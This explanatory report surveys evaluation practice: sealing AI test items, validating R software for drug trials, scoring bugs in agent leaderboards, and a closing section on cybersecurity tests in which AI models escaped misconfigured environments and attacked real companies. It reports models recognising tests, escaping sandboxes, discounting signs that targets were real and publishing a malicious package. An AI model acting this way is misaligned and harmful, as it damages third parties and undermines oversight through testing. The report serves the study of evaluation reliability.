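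Publishing test scenarios can make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested, since it may remember them. But a model can also recognise a private scenario if the user is implausible or the temptation to misbehave is too obvious. Anthropic worked on this problem in Petri, its open-source audit tool, which uses one model to play out public scenarios with the model under test and other models to judge the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes rewriting the scenarios to be more realistic and adding a classifier that sends implausible messages back for revision. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models recognised a test by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic had mainly worked on cases where a model says outright that it is being tested, and had no firm evidence about unspoken recognition.

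Keeping a test secret therefore only partly protects against a model recognizing it. Li and colleagues designed their open tool to work with any test written for Inspect, so an auditor could use it to check, without publishing the items, whether a private test is easy to recognize.

### Ways to keep items sealed

Evaluators can publish the harness and keep the test items private. Bandi and colleagues published their harness, scoring program, task format and 500 tasks, and kept the other 500 tasks private. Because they split the tasks at random, outsiders can learn about the private half by studying the public half. If reviewers found faults in 10% of the public tasks, they could expect a similar share in the private ones.

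Others release a smaller sample. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming test, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. How many to keep private is a trade-off, because a score based on fewer tasks is less precise. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) models the measurement noise as proportional to 1/√h, where h is the fraction of tasks kept private. If an evaluator keeps a quarter of the tasks private and scores models only on those, the noise is double that of the full set.

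Sealing has narrower effects than its supporters sometimes assume. Angulo and colleagues list five ways in which a model can get an answer without having the skill that the test is meant to measure:

1. The item was in the training data.
2. The item was private, but its source was in the training data. For example, a secret genetics test might draw on published case reports.
3. The item asks for a prediction, and the outcome was already known when the model's training ended.
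4. The item is new but follows a familiar pattern. The model may fail if someone changes the names or numbers.
5. The model finds the answer during the test, in leftover files, on the web or by breaking out of the sandbox.

Sealing the test items doesn't stop a model from looking up answers during the test. To catch that, someone has to read the transcripts, and even this can fail if the model escapes its sandbox. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox and into other organisations' systems. Accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key, but investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to monitor the sandbox's boundary separately.

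Evaluators can also replace items on a schedule, so that models have little time to learn them. *LiveClin* (2026), a medical test, has a small private leaderboard with monthly updates. It drew one set of 140 items from case reports published in July 2025 and another from reports published in August. Evaluators could publish each retired set so that outsiders could check old scores. However, experts must keep writing and reviewing items, and a rise in scores from one month to the next may only mean that the new items are easier.

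Finally, a trusted third party could hold the items. For *MCP-Atlas* and *SWE-Bench Pro*, the company Scale AI helped make the test and keeps the sealed part, so outsiders have to trust the company about the quality of those tasks. A separate custodian could let reviewers inspect them and confirm that every developer was tested on the same ones. A simpler but partial remedy is to publish a hash of the sealed set, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the files. Reviewers could later use it to confirm that nobody had swapped the items, but not to judge their quality.

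No custodian can keep a test question completely secret once the auditor uses it. To test a closed model, the auditor normally sends the questions to the developer's servers. Unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions or train on them, the auditor has to treat them as no longer secret.

### Who should see what in a biological-risk test

Some test items could themselves help someone cause harm, such as a question about how to make a virus more infectious, together with its correct answer. Not every biosecurity test has this problem. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a published data set, among tests of biological, chemical and cybersecurity risk. As its name suggests, it measures a stand-in for the dangerous ability. An auditor who wants to measure the ability more directly needs questions that are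 too dangerous to publish.

Suppose an auditor writes 400 such questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. The model answers in its own words, and a judge model grades the answers against rubrics written by virologists. A reasonable division would be:

| Part | The public | A confidential reviewer | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | All of it, under an open licence | All of it | All of it |
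| Scorer | The general code | The general code and the answer keys | The general code |
| Judge prompt | The general instructions | The instructions and every rubric | The general instructions |
| Test items | A few harmless examples | All 400 questions | The harmless examples |
| Transcripts | None | All of them | A few that show dangerous answers |
| Results | Overall score, margin of error and test conditions | The result for each question | Scores by topic |

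The hardest choice is how much to show the developer. The developer needs to see some of the dangerous answers to fix the model, but could also train the model to refuse those particular questions without removing the underlying ability. The auditor could show the developer a few transcripts and drop those questions from later tests. Unlike the makers of a medical test, the auditor could not publish the dropped questions, because they would still be dangerous.

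The public examples are also weak evidence of the other questions' quality, because the auditor picked them for being harmless rather than at random. Only the confidential reviewer can check the rest. The reviewer, who would need to know virology, could pick 100 of the 400 questions at random, grade the model's answers without seeing the judge's scores, and publish how often their grades differed from the judge's. If they differed on 10 answers, the public would know that the judge disagrees with an expert about 10% of the time, give or take 6 points, without seeing any dangerous questions.

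## How open-source software is validated for drug trials

An FDA reviewer can read a sponsor's code and still miss an error, so regulators also expect testing. The E9 guideline doesn't specify the details. Drug companies have mostly worked these out themselves for R, through the R Validation Hub.

### What validation means

The FDA's 1995 *Glossary of Computer System Software Development Terminology* defines validation as establishing "documented evidence which provides a high degree of assurance" that a process will consistently produce a product that meets specifications set in advance. The process could be filling vials or calculating a p-value. For statistical software, the R Validation Hub's *Glossary* divides the definition into accuracy, reproducibility and traceability. The Hub added those words, although its glossary prints them inside the FDA's definition.

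Accuracy means that the software gives the right answer. For example, if it reports that patients' memory scores fell by 2.1 points on average, that is the correct average. The Hub works mainly on accuracy. Companies ensure reproducibility and traceability largely by controlling the computer system that runs R.

They test that system in three stages, which the FDA glossary defines for factory equipment:

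1. **Installation qualification:** staff confirm that the right versions of R and its packages are on the server, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the files.
2. **Operational qualification:** they confirm that the software runs as intended, for example by running a selection of the tests that come with the packages.
3. **Performance qualification:** they confirm that it works under realistic conditions, for example by repeating an analysis whose result they already know.

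A package with a wrong formula could pass the first two stages and perhaps the third. It would give the same wrong answer on every correctly installed server, and its tests would miss the error if the author had taken the expected answers from the package itself. Bargo and colleagues test an installation separately from judging each package's accuracy.

### Why nobody can download validated software

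*A Risk-based Approach to R Validation* (Nicholls and Gotti, 2020) distinguishes three levels of checking. A programmer verifies a piece of code by checking that it and its output appear correct. A company qualifies a system by documenting that it meets its requirements. To validate the system, the company must also add the controls that regulations require, such as restricted access, trained users and an audit trail. A software maker can't supply a customer's trained users, so in this strict sense software "cannot come 'pre-validated'". Most people in the industry use "validation" more loosely, for any documented evidence that software suits its intended use.

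Even in the loose sense, nobody can validate a package for every purpose, because software that averages complete data correctly might still mishandle missing scores. The company using it has to know what its trial requires and find or produce evidence that the package meets those requirements.

SAS users have this duty too, but they can meet much of it by auditing the vendor. For R, Bargo and colleagues suggested a "virtual audit" of the developers' public record. They considered the R Foundation's account of its own procedures sufficient reason to trust the foundation. A company could also trust other developers whose packages it had repeatedly rated as low risk. One candidate was the team behind the tidyverse, a popular, commercially supported family of packages for handling and plotting data.

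Anyone can read an R package's source code, tests and open bug reports. But its maintainers rarely describe how they work, and they have no contract obliging them to answer a drug company's questions. By contrast, an auditor can ask a software vendor directly about its working practices.

Under both arrangements, the party that has to be satisfied with the software did not write it but has a stake in the outcome. The company that validates R is usually the sponsor, whose drug the FDA is judging.

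### The R Validation Hub's framework

The Hub set out its method in a white paper in January 2020, and Bargo and colleagues restated it the following year. A company first separates R's core packages, which come with R, from contributed ones. R's developers test each release of the core packages against known data and known results, and the Hub sees minimal risk in using these packages.

CRAN accepts a contributed package only if its examples run, its own tests pass and it works alongside the archive's other packages. A package that calculates a wrong answer without crashing can meet all these conditions.

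The company then separates the packages its analysts load directly from those R installs in the background because another package needs them. One package can bring in more than 100 others. The framework calls the directly loaded packages "Intended for Use" and the background ones "Imports", and requires a risk assessment only for the first group. A company that follows it must either stop analysts from loading unassessed background packages directly or check the logs to see whether they have.

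Reviewers judge each directly loaded package on four criteria:

- **Purpose:** does the package carry out statistical calculations? A mistake in a statistical model can produce a believable number, while a mistake in rearranging data is usually easier to notice.
- **Maintenance:** does it have documentation, public source code, a list of changes and a place to report bugs? How often do its developers release new versions?
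- **Community usage:** how old is it, how often do people download it, and how many other packages rely on it?
- **Testing:** how much of the code do its tests run? Programmers call this share the test coverage. High coverage means that the tests ran most of the code, not that they compared its output with the right answers.

Bargo and colleagues advised against combining the criteria into one number, because a new reader would find it hard to interpret. They wanted a qualified person to weigh the evidence and a similarly qualified colleague to review the judgement. For a statistical package, the assessor should be a statistician who knows the method. The written assessment then becomes part of the company's evidence.

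If a package looks risky, the company can leave it out of the validated system or test it further. To test it, staff list what the package must do and write a test for each requirement. For a complex method, the best source of expected answers is usually a published result.

The framework is not entirely consistent about when to test. It describes extra tests of low-risk packages as unlikely to reduce the risk much, but it also calls for tests of every statistical modelling function in a directly loaded package, whatever the package's risk rating. Nicholls and Gotti quoted that rule in their workshop with the note "To be challenged later". The rule makes sense for a function that produces a trial's main result, but it is harder to defend for dozens of functions that nobody plans to use.

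### From risk scores to plain measurements

The Hub also built riskmetric, a tool that gathers the evidence automatically. According to the R Validation Hub's *riskmetric* page, the tool finds a source of information about a package, assesses the package against a set of criteria, and turns the assessments into scores, including an overall risk score.

In *Paving the Way for Regulatory Submissions Using R*, Gotti, Krajcik and colleagues demonstrated the scores on dplyr, a tidyverse package for manipulating data. Dplyr scored 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest risk. It scored above 0 mainly because its developers had closed only slightly more than half of the last 30 reported bugs. Gotti and colleagues also took into account that few people had used the version under review because it was very new. They rated that version medium risk and recommended looking at an older one.

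Most users did not apply that much judgement. The R Validation Hub's *riskmetric comparison* explains that riskmetric's default scoring was only meant to demonstrate the workflow, but nearly everyone kept it and some organisations took it for established guidance. The scores were often counterintuitive. The tool converted download counts and error counts to the same 0-to-1 scale, although a 0.3 for downloads is not comparable to a 0.3 for errors.

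After a developers' meeting in April 2025, the Hub began replacing riskmetric with a family of smaller packages. Das and Abercrombie (2025) described the new policy as reporting facts rather than opinions, such as "1M downloads, not 'enough downloads'". The measuring package, val.meter, gives no scores. A Hub reference page lists three metrics for it: the number of errors R's standard automatic check finds in the package being assessed, the package's total downloads, and the number of other packages it requires.

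None of these measurements shows whether the package's statistics are right. A reviewer could see that from the list, but might take a score of 0.2 to mean that someone had checked the statistics. The Hub still plans to recommend ways of interpreting the measurements, but in a separate package.

### Working through one package

The survival package analyses the time until an event, such as a patient's death. A company might use it for the main result of a cancer trial, a comparison of deaths on a drug and on a placebo. In 2026, participants in the roundtable hosted by Japan's PMDA listed the evidence and tests they would want for the package.

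1. **Origin:** survival comes with R, so the Hub's framework treats it as core software with minimal risk. The company could stop here, but continues because the approval of its drug may depend on the result.
2. **Use:** the analysts will load the package directly.
3. **Purpose:** it is statistical. If the program reported that the drug cut the death rate by 30% when the right figure was 20%, nobody would notice from the number alone.
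4. **Maintenance and usage:** its developers still fix bugs, and researchers have used it in many scientific papers.
5. **Testing:** the company runs the functions it needs on data with known answers, reproduces a published result, compares the output with that of SAS, and has someone review the code.
6. **Judgement:** a statistician writes the assessment and a colleague reviews it. They record the version and the functions tested, since the evidence does not cover the rest of the package.

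The roundtable participants classed the survival package as high risk, even though the Hub's framework puts it in the lowest category. The FDA's glossary defines risk as a measure of both the probability and the severity of harm, which helps explain the difference. The Hub was judging how likely the package is to contain an error, while the participants were thinking mostly of how much damage an error would do. A company needs to judge both, because even a very unlikely error may be worth testing for if it could change a trial's main result.

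### When SAS and R disagree and neither is wrong

Comparing an open-source program's results with those from SAS is a natural test, but the two programs can disagree even when both are working correctly. This can happen with the Cox model, a common method for survival data. The model estimates a hazard ratio, the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate on the placebo. For each death, the program compares the patient who died with everyone still at risk at that moment.

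Trials often record only the day of a death. If two patients die on the same day, the data don't show who died first, so the program needs a rule for handling the tie. By default, SAS uses Breslow's method, which counts both patients as fully at risk for both deaths. R's survival package defaults to Efron's method, which counts each of them as only half at risk for the second death, since one of the two had already died.

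Take three patients, two on the drug and one on the placebo. One patient from each group dies on the same day, and the third survives. Write h for the hazard ratio, so that each drug patient has a weight of h and the placebo patient a weight of 1. Everyone at risk then has a combined weight of 2h + 1. For the second death, Efron's method subtracts half the weight of the two who died, (h + 1)/2, which leaves 1.5h + 0.5. Each program looks for the h that makes its formula as large as possible:

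- **Breslow (SAS):** h / (2h + 1)² is largest at h = 1/2, or 0.50.
- **Efron (R):** h / [(2h + 1)(1.5h + 0.5)] is largest at h = 1/√6, or about 0.41.

SAS therefore reports that the drug cuts the death rate by 50%, while R reports 59% from the same data. Both methods are accepted approximations, and a user can set either program to use the other's method. The gap is usually far smaller in a real trial, where tied deaths make up a small part of the data.

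CAMIS (Comparing Analysis Method Implementations in Software), a project whose members come from PHUSE, PSI and the American Statistical Association, documents such differences. The American Statistical Association's conference session *From Comparison to Confidence* (2026) announced that the project had finished its first pass through its planned comparisons. The session's description gives tied survival times and rounding as examples of differences that come from default settings. R rounds 2.5 to 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, while the usual SAS function rounds it to 3.

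Manitz and Zeballos (2023), in *Updates & Pharma Repository*, summarised the project's advice as "Don't default to the defaults", meaning that statisticians should name the exact method and options in the analysis plan. Doing so also makes comparison with SAS a better check on R. Bargo and colleagues accepted such comparisons only where both programs are said to implement exactly the same method, since otherwise a mismatch may not indicate an error.

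### How companies apply the framework

In 2022, several drug companies described their procedures in a series of talks. The R Validation Hub's *Summary of 2022 Case Studies* (2023) counts eight companies, while Manitz and Zeballos counted seven. All of them broadly followed the white paper, sorted packages into two or three risk classes, trusted the core packages and gave great weight to test coverage.

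Companies required between 50% and 80% test coverage for a package to count as low risk, so the same package could pass at one company and fail at another. When a package was risky, some companies wrote their own tests and others let staff use only the functions that already had tests. *Learnings and Reflection from RvalHub Case Studies* (Manitz, Kelkhoff and colleagues, 2023) reported that companies found the work slow and had trouble finding qualified reviewers and suitable test data.

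The R Validation Hub's *R Package Risk Assessment at Novartis* (2022) describes how Novartis rated the risk of R packages using ten yes-or-no questions, each belonging to a low, medium or high risk group. A package received the lowest risk rating for which it had a "yes", so one favourable answer could outweigh several worrying ones. Staff could not install a package with no "yes". For a high-risk package, the requester or a governance team had to test every function the project would use. If that package was on the company's shared system, the quality assurance department also had to approve the results.

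A smaller organisation has fewer people to do this. *Trusting Your R Packages* (Etikala and Duran, 2026) describes the approach of a statistical centre at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, which still uses SAS for most regulatory work. Validating one of the centre's own packages against formal specifications can take several months. The team judged that it could not do the same for about 200 outside packages, which would take 50 years if validated one after another at three months each.

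Instead, the team collected the results of automatic checks for every package. It had hoped to download them from CRAN, but CRAN mainly keeps check results for the current version of each package. Some of the centre's versions were older, so the team had to rebuild those packages and run the checks itself. Each package was then labelled "ERROR" or "NO ERROR".

"NO ERROR" means that the automatic checks found no serious fault, which does not show that the statistics are correct. Etikala and Duran acknowledged that their process does not guarantee correct results for every use. They also ran riskmetric but rejected a single risk score, because it would need agreed weights and thresholds and could hide important context. Study leaders instead use the individual measurements to decide whether a package needs more testing for a particular analysis. The centre requires this assessment only for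 high-profile trials, according to the R Validation Hub's *Our Latest Posts*.

The FDA may be moving towards allocating effort in a similar way. Manitz and Zeballos reported in 2023 that the agency seemed increasingly to evaluate R using a draft guideline on "computer software assurance". The final version, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), covers medical device manufacturing rather than trial statistics, but participants in the Japanese roundtable applied its ideas to R. One group proposed scripted tests for high-risk regulatory analyses and less formal tests for internal work.

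### Is the evidence good enough?

Popularity is probably the weakest of the four criteria. The argument for it is that every user informally tests the package. Krouse (2022) explained in *R package assessment lessons from pharma* that usage can indicate how much people have tried a package in real situations, and whether they are now leaving it for something better. But Novartis staff pointed out that bots can inflate download counts. Lifetime totals also combine all versions, so a release with a new bug is still credited with the downloads of earlier versions.

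A million users will also soon notice a function that crashes, but they may not notice a confidence interval that is slightly too narrow. Popularity is therefore least informative about statistical errors that look plausible, the errors that matter most in a drug trial. In the framework's defense, it never relies on popularity alone, and one group at the Japanese roundtable called it dangerous to rely only on existing evidence for high-risk packages. Download counts can help a company decide what to test first, but they are a poor reason to skip testing the function that produces a trial's main result.

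A second worry is that companies don't examine most of the code they run, since the framework exempts background packages. The rationale is that testing a package also tests the ones it depends on. If the survival package gives the right hazard ratio, the packages it called must have worked, at least for that calculation. This argument fails for functions and options that nobody tested. It also no longer holds once a background package changes, which can happen unintentionally because installing one update can bring in others.

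Companies have partly closed this gap. Several in the 2022 series also ran their measurements on background packages, and Novartis treated a high-risk one as if a user had requested it. For background packages, the Fred Hutchinson team relied on the public archives' automatic checks, and it fixed the versions of the roughly 200 it commonly used. Fixing versions keeps a tested result from changing, but it also leaves any undiscovered bugs in place.

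Dozens of companies are assessing the same packages. Many of them used the same tool with the same default settings, so they probably missed the same problems. Repetition could be useful if each company assessed the packages independently, because one might find what another had missed. Manitz and Zeballos said that inconsistent methods make regulators more likely to question the software.

The Hub's solution is a public repository of packages with evidence of their quality. According to the R Consortium's *Recap learnings and reflection from case studies* (2023), participants in a 2023 discussion wanted a common place for tests that use data in the standard trial format. Progress has been slow. In *Validating R for Pharma*, Das, Manitz and colleagues (2024) expected pilot results in the third quarter of 2024. By November 2025, Das and Abercrombie were describing the repository as a future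 part of a 2026 test with regulators.

A repository would save the most work if it held tests with independently known answers, such as a published hazard ratio and the data behind it. Any company could run these tests on its own server, but it would still have to choose the statistical method for its own trial, including how to treat two deaths on the same day.

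## Errors found in AI evaluation software

Drug companies test R packages because a wrong formula can still produce a believable hazard ratio. AI evaluation software can also produce results that are believable but wrong. In 2026 several researchers checked public AI tests and leaderboards for such errors, and found some large enough to change which system ranked higher.

### Two public leaderboards

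In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two leaderboards for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose developers wanted to make agent evaluation more rigorous. The other belonged to tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tests. Liu used only the scores, code and records that the projects had published, and ran no models.

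HAL includes an older test called tau-bench Airline, which has 50 tasks. In each, an agent handles a request from a simulated airline customer, such as changing a reservation. HAL ran nine models in two scaffolds, which are programs that connect a model to its tools and control when it acts. The Tool-Calling scaffold was specific to this test, while the Generalist scaffold could handle many kinds of task. Liu looked at the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database. On these, Generalist's published score was 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling's overall, and it was lower for eight of the nine models. A reader could easily have concluded that a general-purpose agent is much worse at this work.

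The real cause was the scorer. Tau-bench checks whether the database is in the right state after an episode (one attempt at a task), but only if the episode formally ends. It ends when the agent calls a closing tool, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a marker that ends the conversation. If Generalist changes the flight correctly, tells the customer and exits, the simulated customer usually doesn't answer that last message with the marker, so the scorer never runs and HAL stores a zero.

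The scorer ran on 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist agent's. Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in a copy of the airline system and scored the missing episodes using tau-bench's own rule. The Generalist agent's overall score rose from 0.30 to 0.43 while the Tool-Calling agent's barely changed, which eliminated the 13-point gap between them.

Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks that require no change to the database. Tau-bench passes any attempt at those tasks that leaves the database alone, even if the agent did nothing useful, so the tie doesn't mean that Generalist solved 43% of the tasks in the ordinary sense. On tasks that do require a change, its score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. The clearest errors are 23 episodes on these tasks in which the agent made the required change but HAL recorded a failure. Tool-Calling still scored higher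 with seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points.

A separate fault inflated many of HAL's cost figures, which HAL publishes so that readers can weigh accuracy against price. Its logging software recorded many model calls twice, once in a wrapper library and once in the model provider's own library, and HAL added up both entries. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the true usage and 46 had the right amount. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99, and either is a believable price for 50 tasks. Because the doubling was uneven, it made some agents look expensive next to others. HAL's developers had noticed the duplicate entries and removed them from the transcripts for their own analysis, but the cost column still included them.

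The third error affected the records of agents' actions. To work out the correct final state, tau-bench's scorer resets the database and carries out the reference solution. The software logs those actions in the same list as the agent's, and HAL stored the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the scorer's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record contained the complete reference solution. An auditor reading such a record would think the agent had done everything right.

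In tau2-bench, the error was in the command for rescoring old records, which lets users compare old results with ones from a newer version of the scorer. Some of the telecom tests run in a "solo" mode, in which the agent also operates the customer's tools. The command detected this mode by checking for one agent's name. Four files came from a solo agent with a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt the test without the customer's tools, and every recorded use of them failed. It printed a warning for each failed call but still produced a score, without raising an error. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. A file from the solo agent that the command did recognise kept its original score.

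Correcting a scoring error can change how models rank. Tau2-bench's developers fixed the scorer for its banking tests and announced that old and new scores were not comparable. The fix moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Liu reported the HAL errors to its maintainers on 3 September 2026. They added notices to the leaderboard, dated 5 October, and replied on 7 October that they had reproduced all three errors on their own archive. But by 3 November they had not corrected the numbers. The doubled costs were still there, with a note explaining the fault, and the Generalist scores carried a warning that they were a lower bound. The archived records still mixed the scorer's actions with the agents'. Liu had also reported the underlying faults to the developers of tau-bench and tau2-bench, who had not replied by then. A volunteer had written a fix for the solo-mode check,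 but nobody had merged it into the software.

Liu's own audit needed a correction too. Its first version counted an episode as scored only if the reference solution came at the end of the record, so it wrongly counted 73 Generalist episodes as unscored because the solution was in the middle.

### When a harness misuses a correct scorer

The tau-bench function that put the scorer's actions into HAL's records caused a different error in another harness. Chen (2026) explained in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that the function runs the reference solution and leaves its changes in the database. This does no harm in tau-bench's own program, which uses the function's result and doesn't read the database again. But Chen's harness scored each episode a second time after it had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye passed the database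 check.

Chen took 4,320 archived episodes of four agents attempting 30 retail tasks and replayed the recorded actions on a clean database. The number of episodes that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The replay looks reliable because all 33,402 tool outputs matched the originals character for character.

The correction also changed the agents' ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had led by 0.3 points, a margin too small to be meaningful, and fell to third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus. This ranking applies only to those 30 tasks, and all four agents ran through a single provider. The same function may have caused no errors in other people's harnesses.

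Chen then tested the scoring function like any other program, using eight checks. These included whether scoring an episode twice gives the same verdict, whether the reference solution passes, and whether an agent that achieves nothing fails. To see how well the checks worked, Chen planted 21 faults in each of three test settings. In 57 of the 63 cases, the fault measurably changed the scorer's behaviour, and the checks caught 54 of those. The one fault they missed, in all three settings, was a scorer that suppresses its own internal errors. Chen invented the faults, so the checks may do worse against faults nobody has thought of. The checks also could not run on a second, independently written benchmark.

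Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, described a cruder fault in a harness they had built themselves. Two parts of it, written in different programming languages, assigned different meanings to the same result. A default value in one part hid the other's verdict, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. They tested the parts separately and together and looked at the output, but found the problem only when they inspected the database.

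These faults mostly arose from interactions between two pieces of software, such as a scaffold that ends conversations in its own way and a scorer that waits for a particular ending. Liu thought a code reviewer looking at any one component would probably have approved it.

### Scorers that reject correct work

A harness can also run exactly as planned and still produce the wrong result because the test itself is faulty. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The agents had been using websites, office systems or desktop programs, and the public records included their reasoning, actions and screenshots.

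Two AI models labelled every attempt. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the attempts, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. The remaining labels are based only on the two models' agreement.

| Benchmark | Setting | Failures checked | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
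| VisualWebArena | Websites with images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Questions on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All five | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 22%). WebArena marked an agent's answer wrong even though it correctly listed the five books requested. One OSWorld task required the computer's battery level, but the test machine had no battery data. No errors were found in WorkArena, but this could be partly luck because the counts for individual benchmarks are small.

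These errors all make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 tasks. If the scorer rejected correct work in 10.7% of the other 70, the rate in this sample, the model's real score would be about 37. In a test of hacking or dangerous biology, such errors would make the model look safer than it is. But Dong and colleagues didn't check any attempts that had passed, so they couldn't tell how often these benchmarks accept bad work. The true scores could be higher or lower than the published ones.

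Careful review before release doesn't remove all such faults. Nine subject experts had helped check ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to compare each task's instructions, reference solution and scoring script, and found 12 defects that the benchmark's developers confirmed. One task required the model to list drugs in SMILES, a notation that spells out a molecule's structure. The script searched the list for the drug name "Foscarnet", so a model that followed the instructions could fail. Each file looks reasonable when read alone, which may be why the reviewers missed the mismatch.

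*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents, even though the test had gone through human review, AI-assisted review and deliberate attempts to cheat it. The researchers found the defects using users' reports, records of earlier attempts at the tasks and AI reviewers, and the maintainers decided on each repair. The researchers released the repaired version as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

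The defects fell into three groups, and some tasks belonged to more than one:

- **The scorer and the instructions disagreed (57% of the defective tasks).** One task asked the agent to speed up a database query. Its scorer also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention.
- **Something outside the task had changed (43%).** A package, website or online service no longer worked as it had when the author wrote the task.
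- **The test computer was inadequate (29%).** In some tasks, even the reference solution ran into the memory or disk limit.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Scores moved by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places, but the overall ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean no change. Most of the improvement in scores came from five tasks whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, because the old scorers had been rejecting valid solutions. Some other repairs removed credit that agents hadn't earned. The 28 tasks are only those in which someone found defects, so the repaired version may still contain other defects.

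The two kinds of audit cover different things. Someone can check every task against its instructions and still miss a scorer that never runs, as on HAL. Buchanan and colleagues' method had a similar gap when they tried it on 34 tasks from another collection. It flagged 14 tasks, and people confirmed that 12 were defective, but it missed two bugs in shared scoring code that affected 13 tasks. One bug made the scorer run the agent's program twice.

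### How often users report scoring errors

The audits covered selected targets, so they can't show how common errors are across evaluation software. The broadest evidence comes from *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a study of 57 open harnesses. The study drew harnesses from a curated list and GitHub searches, keeping only active projects with at least 500 "stars", GitHub's equivalent of likes. It collected 19,638 issues (public posts in which users report bugs, request features or ask questions) from these projects.

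The researchers calibrated AI classifiers against labels that people agreed on, then used them to sort 16,560 issues by cause. Roughly 1,400 (8.3%) were scoring errors. Missing features (24.3%), gaps in the documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on user input (17.2%) were each more common.

The 8.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many scores are wrong. As with R packages, users notice a crash more readily than a plausible wrong number. HAL's three errors, for example, would not have counted until Liu reported them. Scoring errors are therefore probably underrepresented in these posts, though nobody knows by how much.

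Only 13 of the 57 harnesses (22.8%) calculated how uncertain a score was. Without a margin of error, a reader can't tell whether a two-point gap is more than chance. Only five harnesses (8.8%) could warn users when a score dropped between runs. Such a warning would have been useful for the telecom result that fell from 0.99 to 0.17.

### Test environments with an unintended internet connection

A fault in the test environment can do more damage than a wrong score. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected, and neither Anthropic nor the company that had built the tests knew it.

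That company was Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks for their developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) named Irregular as the owner of the environment and blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular has accepted that the fault was in its environments. According to CyberScoop, it wrote that internet access "was unintentionally made available" there. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributed most of the problems to controls on internet access. But Anthropic shared the responsibility, because it had written the inaccurate instructions and both companies had access to records that could have revealed the connection. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have checked the connections beforehand or read the transcripts more thoroughly.

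In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public archive of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

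None of this was visible in the test results. Anthropic found the three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs, and it began that search only because OpenAI had disclosed a break-out by its own models. The earliest incident dated from April. The two victims Anthropic could reach by the end of July had noticed nothing.

Anthropic's first search missed a group of transcripts, which it found in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review. The group contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. Anthropic reported the incident in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and wrote that the same partner had built all four tests. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

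The September report also changed the explanation for the incidents, which Anthropic had described in July as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The misconfiguration made the incidents possible but doesn't fully explain the models' behavior.

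Other developers used the same supplier, Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular traced breaches by models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to one issue. Irregular had told all four companies in late July, but they disclosed the breaches separately. Google was the last to do so, in September, when *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies.

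In a separate incident, Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the UK AI Security Institute's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was given internet access deliberately, so the incident doesn't belong on this list.

Finding Irregular's misconfiguration required someone to test the connection or review what the models had done. Publishing the test conditions would not have exposed it, because both companies believed that the models had no internet access and would have published that.

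### What openness contributed

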